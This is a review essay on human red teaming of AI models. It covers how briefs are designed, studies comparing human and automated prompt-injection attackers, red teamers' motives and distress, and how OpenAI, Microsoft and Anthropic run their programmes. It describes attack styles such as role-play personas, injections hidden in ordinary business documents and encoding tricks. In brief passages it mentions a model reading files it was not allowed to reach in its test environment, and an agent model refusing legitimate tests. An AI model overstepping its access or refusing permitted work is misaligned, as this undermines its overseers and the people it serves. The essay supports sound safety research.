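Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) gave red teamers a much more structured brief in *STAR*. Software wrote separate instructions for each conversation by combining up to five elements: a rule to get the model to break, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate, a topic the attacker chose and, for some rules, a demographic group to target. In January 2024, 225 people used these instructions in 8,360 conversations.

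To see what the conversations covered, the researchers sorted a sample of them into 20 clusters by similarity. They included samples from the Anthropic exercise, from a public exercise at the hacking conference DEF CON, and from conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. The published cluster counts make it possible to calculate the variety index from earlier, which is the chance that two random items belong to different kinds:

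| Exercise | Brief | Share in the three largest clusters | Variety index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open | 52% | 0.88 |
| DEF CON | Open | 43% | 0.90 |
| STAR | Structured | 56% | 0.86 |

The structured brief directed the attacks toward topics the researchers had chosen, but did not make them more varied overall. The largest STAR clusters were about gender bias, racism and medical topics, all of which the instructions asked for. The brief also spread the attacks fairly evenly over the demographic groups. The open briefs produced concentrations too, but in areas nobody had specifically chosen. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions don't guarantee broader coverage, and these numbers support that conclusion, although the three exercises also differed in their models, dates and participants.

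However, the clusters mostly reflect topics. Anna's attacks, which used one trick on twenty topics in the earlier example, would look very diverse on this measure. STAR therefore shows that a company can steer people towards particular harms, but not that a structured brief helps them find new methods.

All three red teams also neglected what bothered real users. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of the red teams' conversations. Another 13% were about software and images, which came up in only 12 of the red teams' more than 11,000 conversations. This is partly because STAR's participants couldn't upload files, but a red team that thinks only about attackers will also overlook failures in ordinary use.

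Weidinger and colleagues suspect that such detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest offering the elements as inspiration instead. That fits the app-design experiments, in which people were more original when given the same list as ideas instead of requirements.

### Attacking a model about your own group

STAR also tested whether people are better at provoking prejudice against a group they belong to. Members of the target group carried out about half of the attacks on it, and outsiders carried out the rest. There was no significant difference in success between the two.

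Membership of the target group made more difference to judging. Annotators from the group decided that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper gives 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Neither figure fits the rest of the table, where outsiders' rates for hate speech and stereotypes were both 41%, so their overall rate should also be 41%. The real gap is probably around five percentage points, rather than the 15 implied by the text. Of the two categories, only hate speech showed a significant difference (50% against 41%). Members of the target group were more likely to object to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, which an outsider could easily miss.

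This is a good reason to have members of a group judge attacks aimed at it. The case for having them write the attacks is weaker. However, writers with equal success rates could still have produced different kinds of attack, which the researchers didn't compare.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, looked more closely at how people use their own experience. In South Korea, graduates of universities outside the Seoul area face a widespread prejudice that they are less able. Twenty students and graduates of these universities spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT to express this prejudice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. On average, they rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10.

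Some attacks drew on knowledge an outsider might not have. For example, a private tutor had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and wrote a scene about such a parent. But the methods varied less than the stories. Seventeen of the 20 participants had the model play a prejudiced character, one of six approaches on the researchers' hint card. One participant used this approach in five of eight attacks and changed only the character and the setting.

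This looks like the design fixation described earlier, although the study had no comparison group without a hint card. Participants said they would have preferred examples about their own stereotype, or other people's successful prompts. Either might have helped them succeed but also made their attacks even more alike.

The success rate of 63% is hard to interpret because the attackers judged their own results. People who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes (*r* = 0.49). They may have been better attackers, or they may have noticed prejudice that others would have overlooked. The STAR results make the second explanation plausible.

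### People against automated attackers

There was good evidence in 2025 that people could still outperform automated attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using several automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

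"Collectively" means that one success by anyone was enough. If each of 500 people had only a 1% chance of breaking a particular scenario, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them would break it. The result shows that a large crowd is powerful, but not that a typical member was better than the software.

The evidence that people are simply better than automated attackers at prompt injection is out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the prompt injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

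But the test gave both sides the same ready-made scenarios, so neither could score by inventing a new one. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), acknowledges in a footnote that people might find new scenarios or classes of attack that the software would miss. It also describes one of the software's attacks as new at the time of discovery.

### Seven experts and two automated attackers

In *Render Before Reading* (September 2026), Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. They hired seven experienced red teamers through a specialist company, for a total of 144 hours and about $20,000. The red teamers could see each model's reply and the actions it tried to take, and adjust their next attempt. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model, so each successful attack cost about $52.

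The researchers also used two automated attackers. One learned by trial and error to write short additions to a fixed attack, and the other was an agent that proposed complete attacks, tested them and revised them. The researchers then pooled the attacks from all three sources and tried every one on every model. The table shows how many of 42 test cases each group broke without the picture defence, where a case combines a banking task with a goal for the attacker:

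| Target model | Broken by the experts' attacks | Broken by any attack | Did the software attack it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | No |

The paper reports 45 cases in the pooled results, but the published percentages for these four models correspond to whole numbers of cases only if the total is 42. The two columns should therefore be comparable.

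On GPT-5.4 mini, the automated attacks broke 15 cases that the experts' attacks had not. On the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Opus, they broke no additional cases. This doesn't establish that people are still needed for the hardest targets, because the automated attackers had developed their attacks against other models, while the experts had worked on these models directly. The table also has no column for the automated attacks alone, so we can't tell how many cases only the experts broke.

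The experts' attacks did have a recognisable style. They repeatedly hid the instruction in an ordinary business document, with no official-sounding commands and no role-play. This worked against Opus in several cases where more elaborate attacks often failed. The software found, among other things, an odd fragment of text that named neither an action nor a target, which a person would be unlikely to think of. However, the automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues also found an ordinary-looking attack, disguised as a routine company policy.

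To protect privacy, the researchers kept the experts' attacks but no data about the experts themselves. We therefore can't tell how many of the seven experts thought of the business document, or what those who did were like.

### What people still add

To learn what people find that software misses, researchers would have to sort the successful attacks from both by type and count the types that only one of them found. Success rates don't measure this difference. *AutoPI* (2026) describes an automated attacker that did well on success rate but found fewer than a third as many distinct vulnerabilities as another. Zhang and colleagues plan to release their data, so someone could then sort the 386 successful human attacks and compare them with the automated ones.

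Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* quotes a developer of a red-teaming agent who thinks skilled people are still better at reasoning over long attacks, deceiving people in ways that depend heavily on context, combining weaknesses in new ways and attacking unfamiliar kinds of system. The developer hadn't formally compared the agent with people. The model running the agent also sometimes refused to help with legitimate tests that it misclassified as harmful.

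*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, the 2026 review of human and automated exercises, also concludes that people can use judgment to turn background information into a plan of attack, whereas automated attackers need the method spelled out. I think a sensible division of labour would be for people to look for untested parts of a product and describe what might go wrong there, and for software to then try thousands of variations. People's advantage may not last, since automated attackers went from losing to winning on fixed scenarios in less than a year. A company could check whether it still holds by occasionally giving its software and its people the same unfamiliar product, with no scenarios prepared in advance.

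### Why people say they attack models

Motivation matters when people explore unfamiliar products. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in the weeks after ChatGPT came out. Most of them attacked models in their own time. They included an artist, a game designer, several scientists and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm.

Curiosity and fun were common motives. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one interviewee said. Another described getting stuck for an hour or two in a sort of trance, trying one variation after another. Many also worried about risks such as misinformation or automated hacking, and some wanted to show that the companies' safeguards didn't work. A few hoped the hobby would lead to a job, and many mentioned the attention they got online.

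The people interviewed all said they didn't want to hurt anyone, but some of their favourite games were getting a model to suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. Similarly, some people may score high on revenge tests because they enjoy playing with a taboo when nothing bad will come of it. This suggests that a company can find people who like inventing harmful requests without looking for malevolent people.

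Inie and colleagues admit that people would be unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. They also looked for people who shared their attacks openly, and then made the absence of malice part of their definition of red teaming. Someone who keeps a working attack secret in order to use it would not have been in the sample.

The interviewees borrowed freely from one another and changed what they borrowed, which one compared to improvised comedy. Another said that having a concrete goal gave them ideas, which is an argument against only telling red teams to "be creative". Most had no organised record of what they had tried, although many thought they should. A company that hires hobbyists will therefore need to keep the records itself to know which attacks are new.

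A later study found rather different motives among researchers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, 15 of them PhD students, who had created or reused collections of attacks for testing models. Some had become interested after seeing jailbreaks on Reddit, and one had started by entering a competition. Others wanted to improve a technique, help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act or make models safer.

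Twenty of the 22 thought of red teaming as searching an enormous space of possible prompts. They valued broad coverage, and several warned that a collection can appear to cover a lot even when many of its prompts differ by only a few words. But 19 studied only single messages, not longer conversations. One said rewriting prompts contributed little technically and preferred to work on training methods. That preference makes sense for someone with a career in machine learning, but it could steer talented people away from the slow manual work that might uncover a new kind of attack.

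### What interviews can show about motive

Both groups of interviewees were largely self-selected. Inie and colleagues started with the people most active in online discussions and asked them to recommend others. They approached 12 people who weren't men, and only four agreed to take part. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people, starting with those whose work was most popular. Only 22 accepted, including three of the 16 invited from industry.

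People who enjoy attacking models are more likely to post about it, know others who do it and agree to an hour-long interview. Those who tried it, hated it and stopped are mostly missing from the interviews. The interviews are therefore good evidence that curiosity, play and concern motivate some red teamers, but not that these motives are typical, particularly among people who do the work for a wage.

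It is plausible that curious people find more new attacks, because interest in the work predicted its quality better than incentives did in the meta-analysis by Cerasoli and colleagues. But the interviews with the 28 hobbyists don't show this, because the hobbyists had already become known for their attacks, and success can make an activity more fun. A company could test the idea by asking recruits about their motives before they start, then counting the new kinds of attack each of them finds over the next year.

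### Distress and moral strain

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) reviews reports that some red teamers suffered from guilt, poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and other symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even though they knew they were talking to a machine. The paper relates this to moral injury, the guilt and shame that people can feel after committing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Unlike content moderators, who see terrible things that other people have written, red teamers have to ask for such material, often while pretending to be someone who wants it.

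The reports come mainly from interviews and journalism, so they don't show how common these problems are. At Anthropic in 2022, the workers said they enjoyed the task, and the reviewers who read their conversations reported more positive than negative emotions about it. But the workers could choose topics they were comfortable with, the reviewers' survey was optional, and anyone who found the work upsetting could stop accepting tasks. A full-time employee assigned to red-team a model on child abuse or terrorism has much less choice.

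Kim and colleagues measured people's feelings immediately before and after their 45 minutes of attacks. The effect sizes below compare the average change with how much the changes varied between people:

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
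| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | – |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | – |

The effects were large for such a short session. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. The researchers recommended follow-up support for them. But 14 participants said the session was too short and were disappointed to stop. In the interviews, participants also described a sense of power and purpose from protecting their group against biased AI. A manager therefore can't assume that someone who is keen to continue is unharmed.

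The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate distress caused by the prejudice from distress caused by doing a difficult task under time pressure. Participants who found the task more frustrating had a larger increase in negative feelings (*r* = 0.54), which suggests that the difficulty contributed. Those who reported more effort tended to lose more self-esteem (*r* = −0.58). With only 20 participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to −0.2, but it would be worrying if trying harder made people more vulnerable to harm.

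One response would be to hire people whom nothing upsets, but nobody seems to have tested whether callous people cope better with red teaming. They could also be poor judges of which outputs would hurt others. If distressing work drives out the more scrupulous people, a team might become more callous without anyone intending it.

### Support for red teamers

Ganguli and colleagues warned workers in advance about upsetting content. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and had a group chat with each other and the researchers. Kim and colleagues screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and turned away seven. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress during the sessions, and participants could stop at any time with full pay. After the task, participants did a five-minute breathing meditation, had a debriefing and received details of a free counselling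 service. None reported lasting distress.

That is encouraging, but because everyone got the same support, it doesn't show which of these measures helped, or whether any did. The participants also filled in the last questionnaire before the meditation, so the results in the table can't show whether meditating calmed them down.

A company could run a fairly simple trial to test whether guided breaks reduce distress more than ordinary ones. It would randomly give some red teamers a guided break after each session and the others an ordinary break of the same length, then measure distress after the break and again the next morning. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people in each group. The company should also record who asks to change topic or leaves the project, because otherwise the people the work harmed most would be missing from the results.

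## What red-teaming programmes say they do

AI companies have run red teams for several years, and some have published accounts of whom they recruit, how they brief people and what they record. These accounts help show how far practice already matches the psychological research, but the organisers wrote most of them and chose what to disclose.

### Thirty-eight exercises with human attackers

The broadest evidence is the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues, which covers 228 works on AI red teaming: 38 about human attackers and 190 about automated ones. It identifies thirteen ways in which instructions vary. The ones that matter most for managing people are the expertise required, the content of the brief, the time allowed, whether people work alone and what they get in return. An appendix sorts many of the human exercises into categories. Counting the entries gives these totals:

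| Design choice | Exercises classified, out of 38 | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 15 | 12 used security or subject experts, 2 crowdworkers, 1 the general public |
| Scope | 26 | 21 named specific kinds of harm, 5 were open-ended |
| Methods | 20 | 16 allowed any method, 4 set restrictions |
| Duration | 9 | 2 took under an hour, 4 took hours or days, 3 took weeks |
| Grouping | 19 | 14 had people work alone, 5 used teams |
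| Incentives | 14 | 12 offered money, 2 offered something else |

Most of the exercises with a known format were individual, and most of those with a known incentive were paid. Only eight exercises had both a known format and a known incentive, and five of those were individual and paid. The review lists no incentive for the other 24 exercises, probably because the published reports didn't mention one.

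The exercises also varied within these categories. The time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals. One of the few team exercises, on healthcare, divided people into 12 groups of three to five.

Published reports often leave out the brief given to red teamers. Some researchers release the full text, some withhold it to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without describing the brief. Feffer and colleagues don't count how many fall into each group. Even a complete written brief can be misleading for an in-person event, because the organisers may have explained or changed things aloud. These omissions matter because the wording of the brief affected success rates in the simulations described earlier.

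In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues said that the meaning of red teaming was unclear, and argued that treating it as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater". They listed questions for organisers to answer before starting. Programmes would be much easier to compare if they all published their answers.

### Recruiting by expertise and background

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain that the company first decides what to test and then looks for suitable people. For the language model GPT-4, its priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. The company may also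 consider education, gender, age, location and languages when choosing a group.

OpenAI's 2023 call for members of its Red Teaming Network sought people from fields as varied as chemistry, law, child safety, persuasion and anthropology. Applicants didn't need experience with AI. OpenAI said it most valued their willingness to engage and bring their own perspective. It planned to choose people who suited each project and to emphasise new perspectives in later projects. It also told applicants that even five hours a year would be useful.

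Applications closed in December 2023, so the call may not reflect current policy. But it fits the earlier suggestions to recruit people with different kinds of knowledge and to keep bringing in new people.

Microsoft relies mainly on a permanent in-house team, set up in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Microsoft brings in outside experts when neither its staff nor a language model can judge how dangerous an answer is, for example in medicine. It has also worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The paper doesn't explain how Microsoft chooses the team's members.

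Anthropic draws attackers from several sources. According to its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages workers through data-work platforms for adversarial testing and other tasks. Its own staff run most evaluations, and outside evaluators test various versions of a model. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic also invites security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, so people it did not select can contribute.

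Public exercises are less selective. The UK AI Security Institute's contest with Gray Swan had no formal entry requirement, although Feffer and colleagues note that the organisers assumed in their brief that people were good at breaking agents. Feffer and colleagues class the participants in an exercise by Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public red teaming, as crowdworkers with an open-ended task and a free choice of methods. Google DeepMind's STAR exercise instead matched some attackers to the demographic group that an attack concerned.

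None of these descriptions of recruitment mentions a test of personality, creativity or divergent thinking. The review's thirteen dimensions include expertise but no psychological trait. Some programmes may still use such tests, since companies rarely publish their interview procedures and a data-work platform might screen people in ways its clients never describe. But a company that wants to try a creativity test has no obvious public example to copy, and no published data on whether high scorers find more new kinds of attack.

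### How programmes brief people

The review found that instructions for AI attackers typically begin by assigning a role, such as an expert red-teaming assistant, and often add that no ethical or legal limits apply. Instructions for people typically begin with an objective instead, and often include rules about what not to do.

This difference has practical reasons. A developer has to overcome an AI attacker's safety training, whereas human red-teamers already know they have permission to attack and mainly need to know its limits. Still, the psychology of moral restraint suggests that a scrupulous person might hold back after reading a long list of prohibitions. Most of the human exercises that the review could classify avoided this problem by letting people use any method.

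Gray Swan told the cybersecurity professionals who earned $2,000 to attack computer systems as they normally would for a client, putting severe weaknesses first and judging for themselves what was worth their time. They could demonstrate that a destructive action was possible but not carry it out. These are sensible instructions for a security test, but asking people to work "as you normally would" is almost the opposite of asking for something new. Anthropic did ask for creativity in its 2022 brief, and KAIST asked for diverse examples.

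Ahmad and colleagues describe two kinds of brief at OpenAI. When the company wants to discover new risks, it often gives people open-ended instructions and lets them test the model as they choose. When it wants to check particular risks, it may specify the subject, the threat and the format of the results. This is largely the approach one would choose based on the app-design experiments.

However, OpenAI's own staff usually define the problem before outside red teamers arrive. They choose the first priorities using early test results and their knowledge of the model, and ideally write down who might cause what harm to whom. The outsiders can then refine or broaden those priorities. Someone who sees the problem entirely differently could still be useful, but has to depart from the company's starting point.

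The interface people use can also narrow their thinking. Ahmad and colleagues explain that one like ChatGPT encourages exploration, while one designed for labelling data steers people into specific tasks. Testing an early version of the model without safeguards can help explore unknown risks, but the findings may be out of date by the time the company releases the model. Attackers testing that version also have no safeguards to get around, so they may discover new harms without needing a new kind of jailbreak.

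### Scammers, distressed users and average users

Microsoft's red team makes the most systematic use of roles. For each operation, it specifies an "actor" (the person it is imitating), the system, the methods, the weakness and the resulting harm. The actor need not be an attacker. In the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the actors are two unspecified "adversarial users", a scammer, a user in distress and an average user.

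The scammer is the closest to the attacker personas discussed earlier. To find out whether a language model could persuade people to do something risky, the team jailbroke one, gave it information about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech software so that it could talk to a victim. Here the role came with a goal and some relevant knowledge.

Research on malevolent creativity doesn't cover the distressed and average users, because they don't intend harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that it is probably worse for a model to produce harmful content for an innocent user than for someone who has worked hard to get it. Playing innocent users could also help correct the neglect of ordinary use found in the STAR comparison.

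The team recommends starting with the possible harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. This is a form of problem construction, and could lead people to attack a part of the product they would otherwise ignore. The team also recommends prioritising simple techniques, because real attackers are more likely to use them. This advice is good for predicting ordinary crime but less useful for finding attacks nobody has thought of.

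OpenAI seems to use roles more loosely. It may give red teamers a threat to consider, but Ahmad and colleagues don't describe assigning anyone a particular character. They say the work requires people to "think like adversaries" and list this among the reasons it can be psychologically harmful.

### Pay and teamwork

In its 2023 call, OpenAI promised to pay network members for time spent on projects. The company's later paper recommends fair compensation but gives no rates. Anthropic's card describes a commitment to fair and ethical pay for crowdworkers, with standards for their wellbeing written into contracts, but that description gives no rate. Microsoft's paper doesn't discuss pay. Its team members are presumably salaried, but it's unclear whether any of them get a bonus for an unusual find.

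Paying red-teamers for their time lets them spend an afternoon on an idea that fails, but gives them no financial reason to look for a new kind of attack. None of these accounts describes a bonus for novelty, although Anthropic's 2024 bounty required novelty.

Some organisers add a moral appeal to their briefs. The review quotes a brief for an Anthropic exercise that told people their contributions could help safety measures keep up with AI. Such an appeal might help scrupulous recruits in particular, but no one seems to have compared briefs with and without one.

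The accounts contain little about how red teamers work together. OpenAI calls the people on a project a cohort, but each person documents findings separately, and company staff then combine them. Ahmad and colleagues don't explain whether cohort members talk to one another. Documenting findings separately avoids the losses that come from brainstorming together, but may also rule out the benefits of exchanging ideas.

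At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and leaves the product teams to fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeating this cycle several times, and suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack and defence continue side by side, may work better than a single round. Purple teaming comes closest to the kind of competition that the psychological research supports, because the attackers face the people defending the model.

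### Recording what people find

A programme has to record which attacks are novel to know whether a recruitment or briefing method produces them. Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's usual reporting format, which asks for the prompt, the model's response, the category of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. They don't list a field for whether the attack method was new.

The company's staff do check afterwards whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they ask whether they need a new policy or should change how the model behaves. This can identify a harm the company hadn't considered. For example, people testing GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. But the check wouldn't identify an entirely new way of getting a model to break an old rule, because a policy would already cover the violation.

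OpenAI's red teamers have found new methods. Some got around DALL-E's safeguards against sexual images by describing things that only look like what the system prohibited, and the company strengthened the safeguards before releasing the system. Others found that GPT-4 could read and write text in certain encodings, which led the company to develop further tests. These examples show that human red teams make discoveries, but they don't show how often, or what sort of person makes them.

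Microsoft's system is better suited to counting kinds of attack. Whenever possible, the team matches each technique to an entry in one of two public catalogues from MITRE, an American research organisation. One covers conventional cyberattacks and the other attacks on AI. An attack that matches neither might be new, or the catalogues might be out of date. The team could calculate what share of its successful attacks have no match and see whether that share rises when it changes the brief, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report no such figure.

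Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it give attackers that their existing tools don't?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker discover or obtain it?

The sum of the scores gives an initial level between 0 and 4. The first question compares the result with what already exists, so it measures how new the attacker's gain is, but not how new the method is. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find a famous software flaw. The jailbreak counts as severe in 2021, before other tools can find the flaw, but gets the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw.

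The last question counts against novel methods. Suppose two jailbreaks score the same on the first three questions. One is already on a public forum, so it gets full marks for discoverability. The other took a specialist months to find, and the specialist has told only Anthropic, so it gets zero. The public jailbreak scores higher overall, even though the developer may learn far more from the secret one.

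This is reasonable for a scale that measures danger, because criminals can use the public jailbreak immediately. Anthropic can also raise the final rating if a jailbreak exploits a fundamental weakness that will take a long time to fix, which may be true of some new kinds of attack. But a company that paid bounties strictly according to such a scale would give people a reason to submit jailbreaks that are already circulating.

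### Automated tests in 2026

Automated attackers now do much of the measurement. The robustness section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests that use a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from attacker models such as GPT-Red, and others in which automated attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns. OpenAI also retests the model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Its summary mentions external jailbreak testing and human red teaming, but doesn't identify the people involved or explain how OpenAI pays them.

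Human ideas still enter these tests indirectly. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's prompt-injection contests, many of them presumably written by contestants. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks already existed, so the result doesn't measure how Astra would fare against new kinds.

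OpenAI's method partly addresses unfamiliar attacks, because half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker whose output the company hadn't used to train Astra. If Astra resists those prompts too, it has probably learned more than how to recognise its training examples. But an attack can be absent from the training data and still be familiar to security researchers, so this is a weaker test of novelty than comparing attacks with a record of known kinds.

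### Practice compared with the psychology

The table below compares the main predictions from earlier sections with documented practice. "No evidence" means the programme accounts discussed here are inconclusive.

| Design choice | What the psychology predicts | Documented practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative ability | More harmful ideas, perhaps slightly more original | No documented test | No evidence |
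| Dark traits | Little gain in originality | No documented test | No evidence |
| Knowledge of offenders or a field | A larger stock of ideas | Subject experts and security professionals | Agreement |
| Variety of people | Different knowledge leads to different attacks | OpenAI mixes backgrounds and languages | Agreement |
| Defining the problem | Redefining it may reveal new kinds of attack | OpenAI's staff set priorities, which outsiders can broaden | Partial agreement |
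| Attacker roles | May free up ideas, but imagining a role alone doesn't improve forecasts | Microsoft specifies an actor; most human briefs set a goal | Partial agreement |
| Asking for originality | Raises originality | Some briefs ask for it; Gray Swan's asks for severity and value | Partial agreement |
| Lists of harms | Suggestions allow more originality than requirements | OpenAI uses open briefs to explore and fixed ones to check | Agreement |
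| Examples | Common ones may narrow people's ideas | Some briefs include them and others don't | Partial agreement |
| Time | Longer limits raise originality | From 30 minutes to two weeks | Partial agreement |
| Anger or threat | A weak and possibly brief gain | No documented use | No evidence |
| Competition | Better against defenders than against each other | Contests rank attackers against each other | Conflict |
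| Teamwork | Work alone first, then exchange ideas | Mostly individual work, with little sign of exchange | Partial agreement |
| Pay | Reward originality directly | Mostly pay for time or successes | Conflict |

Where a programme's practice matches the psychological research in this table, the match doesn't confirm the research. OpenAI and Microsoft recruit experts because they need expert judgment, and none of the programmes has published a comparison showing that experts find more new kinds of attack than other people do. The conflicts don't show that the programmes are wrong either, because the psychological studies asked people to imagine revenge, list uses for bricks or design apps.

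The conflict over pay is probably the most important. Contest organisers have shown that large prizes attract thousands of attempts, so they could easily change what they reward. The disagreement over competition matters less, because a contest can rank attackers against each other and still feel like a joint effort to beat the developer. Organisers could ask contestants which way they see it.

### Why programmes depart from the psychology

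Companies have good reasons to care more about expertise than creativity. A creative person without the right training may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous or nonsense. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become more sophisticated, and Bullwinkel and colleagues have found language models unreliable as judges in specialised fields.

But judging an attack and inventing one are different jobs, so a company could have inventive non-experts write attacks and specialists assess the results. In the exercises that the review could classify, far more people wrote attacks than only evaluated outputs, and many did both. Separating the jobs would cost more and expose more people to dangerous material, so it makes most sense for harms that an ordinary person can understand, such as fraud.

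Legal protection is another reason to use small groups of vetted people. An outsider who attacks a commercial model may break its terms of service. Feffer and colleagues emailed several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no replies and did not test those models. A formal programme avoids this problem by specifying who may attack what, and its lawyers will want clear limits. Ahmad and colleagues note that legal or intellectual property concerns can make outside testing impractical.

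Personality tests would create further legal risks. In some countries, an employer that rejects applicants because of a test may have to show that the test is relevant to the job. This would be easier with a work sample, but hard with a personality test, because nobody has shown that a creativity or malevolence score predicts success at attacking AI.

Another reason is that companies need to cover risks they already know about before they release a model. Anthropic uses outside testing to help assess particular risk areas and decide whether to launch a model, under a framework meant to satisfy rules in California and the European Union. A manager can schedule tests of twenty known risks and report that the team completed them, but a team that spends a month looking for a new kind of attack may have nothing to show a regulator.

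If most criminals use simple methods, a developer may prevent more harm by completely blocking a familiar trick than by finding a strange one that few people would ever try. This is a good argument for spending most of the effort on familiar attacks, but not all of it, because unusual methods can soon appear on public forums.

Cost has the same effect. Ahmad and colleagues describe external red teaming as expensive and slow, and recommend turning its results into automated tests that the company can repeat cheaply. Microsoft considers fully manual testing impractical because it has so many products. Both companies expect automation to free people for work that needs human judgment, which could eventually leave more time for exploration.

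Companies have reason to keep their red teams small and the findings private. Early access to a model can give a researcher or business an advantage over competitors, and a new jailbreak can help criminals if it leaks before the developer fixes it. The attacks that would best show whether a programme finds anything new are also the riskiest to publish, so some companies may keep much better records of novelty than their public documents suggest.
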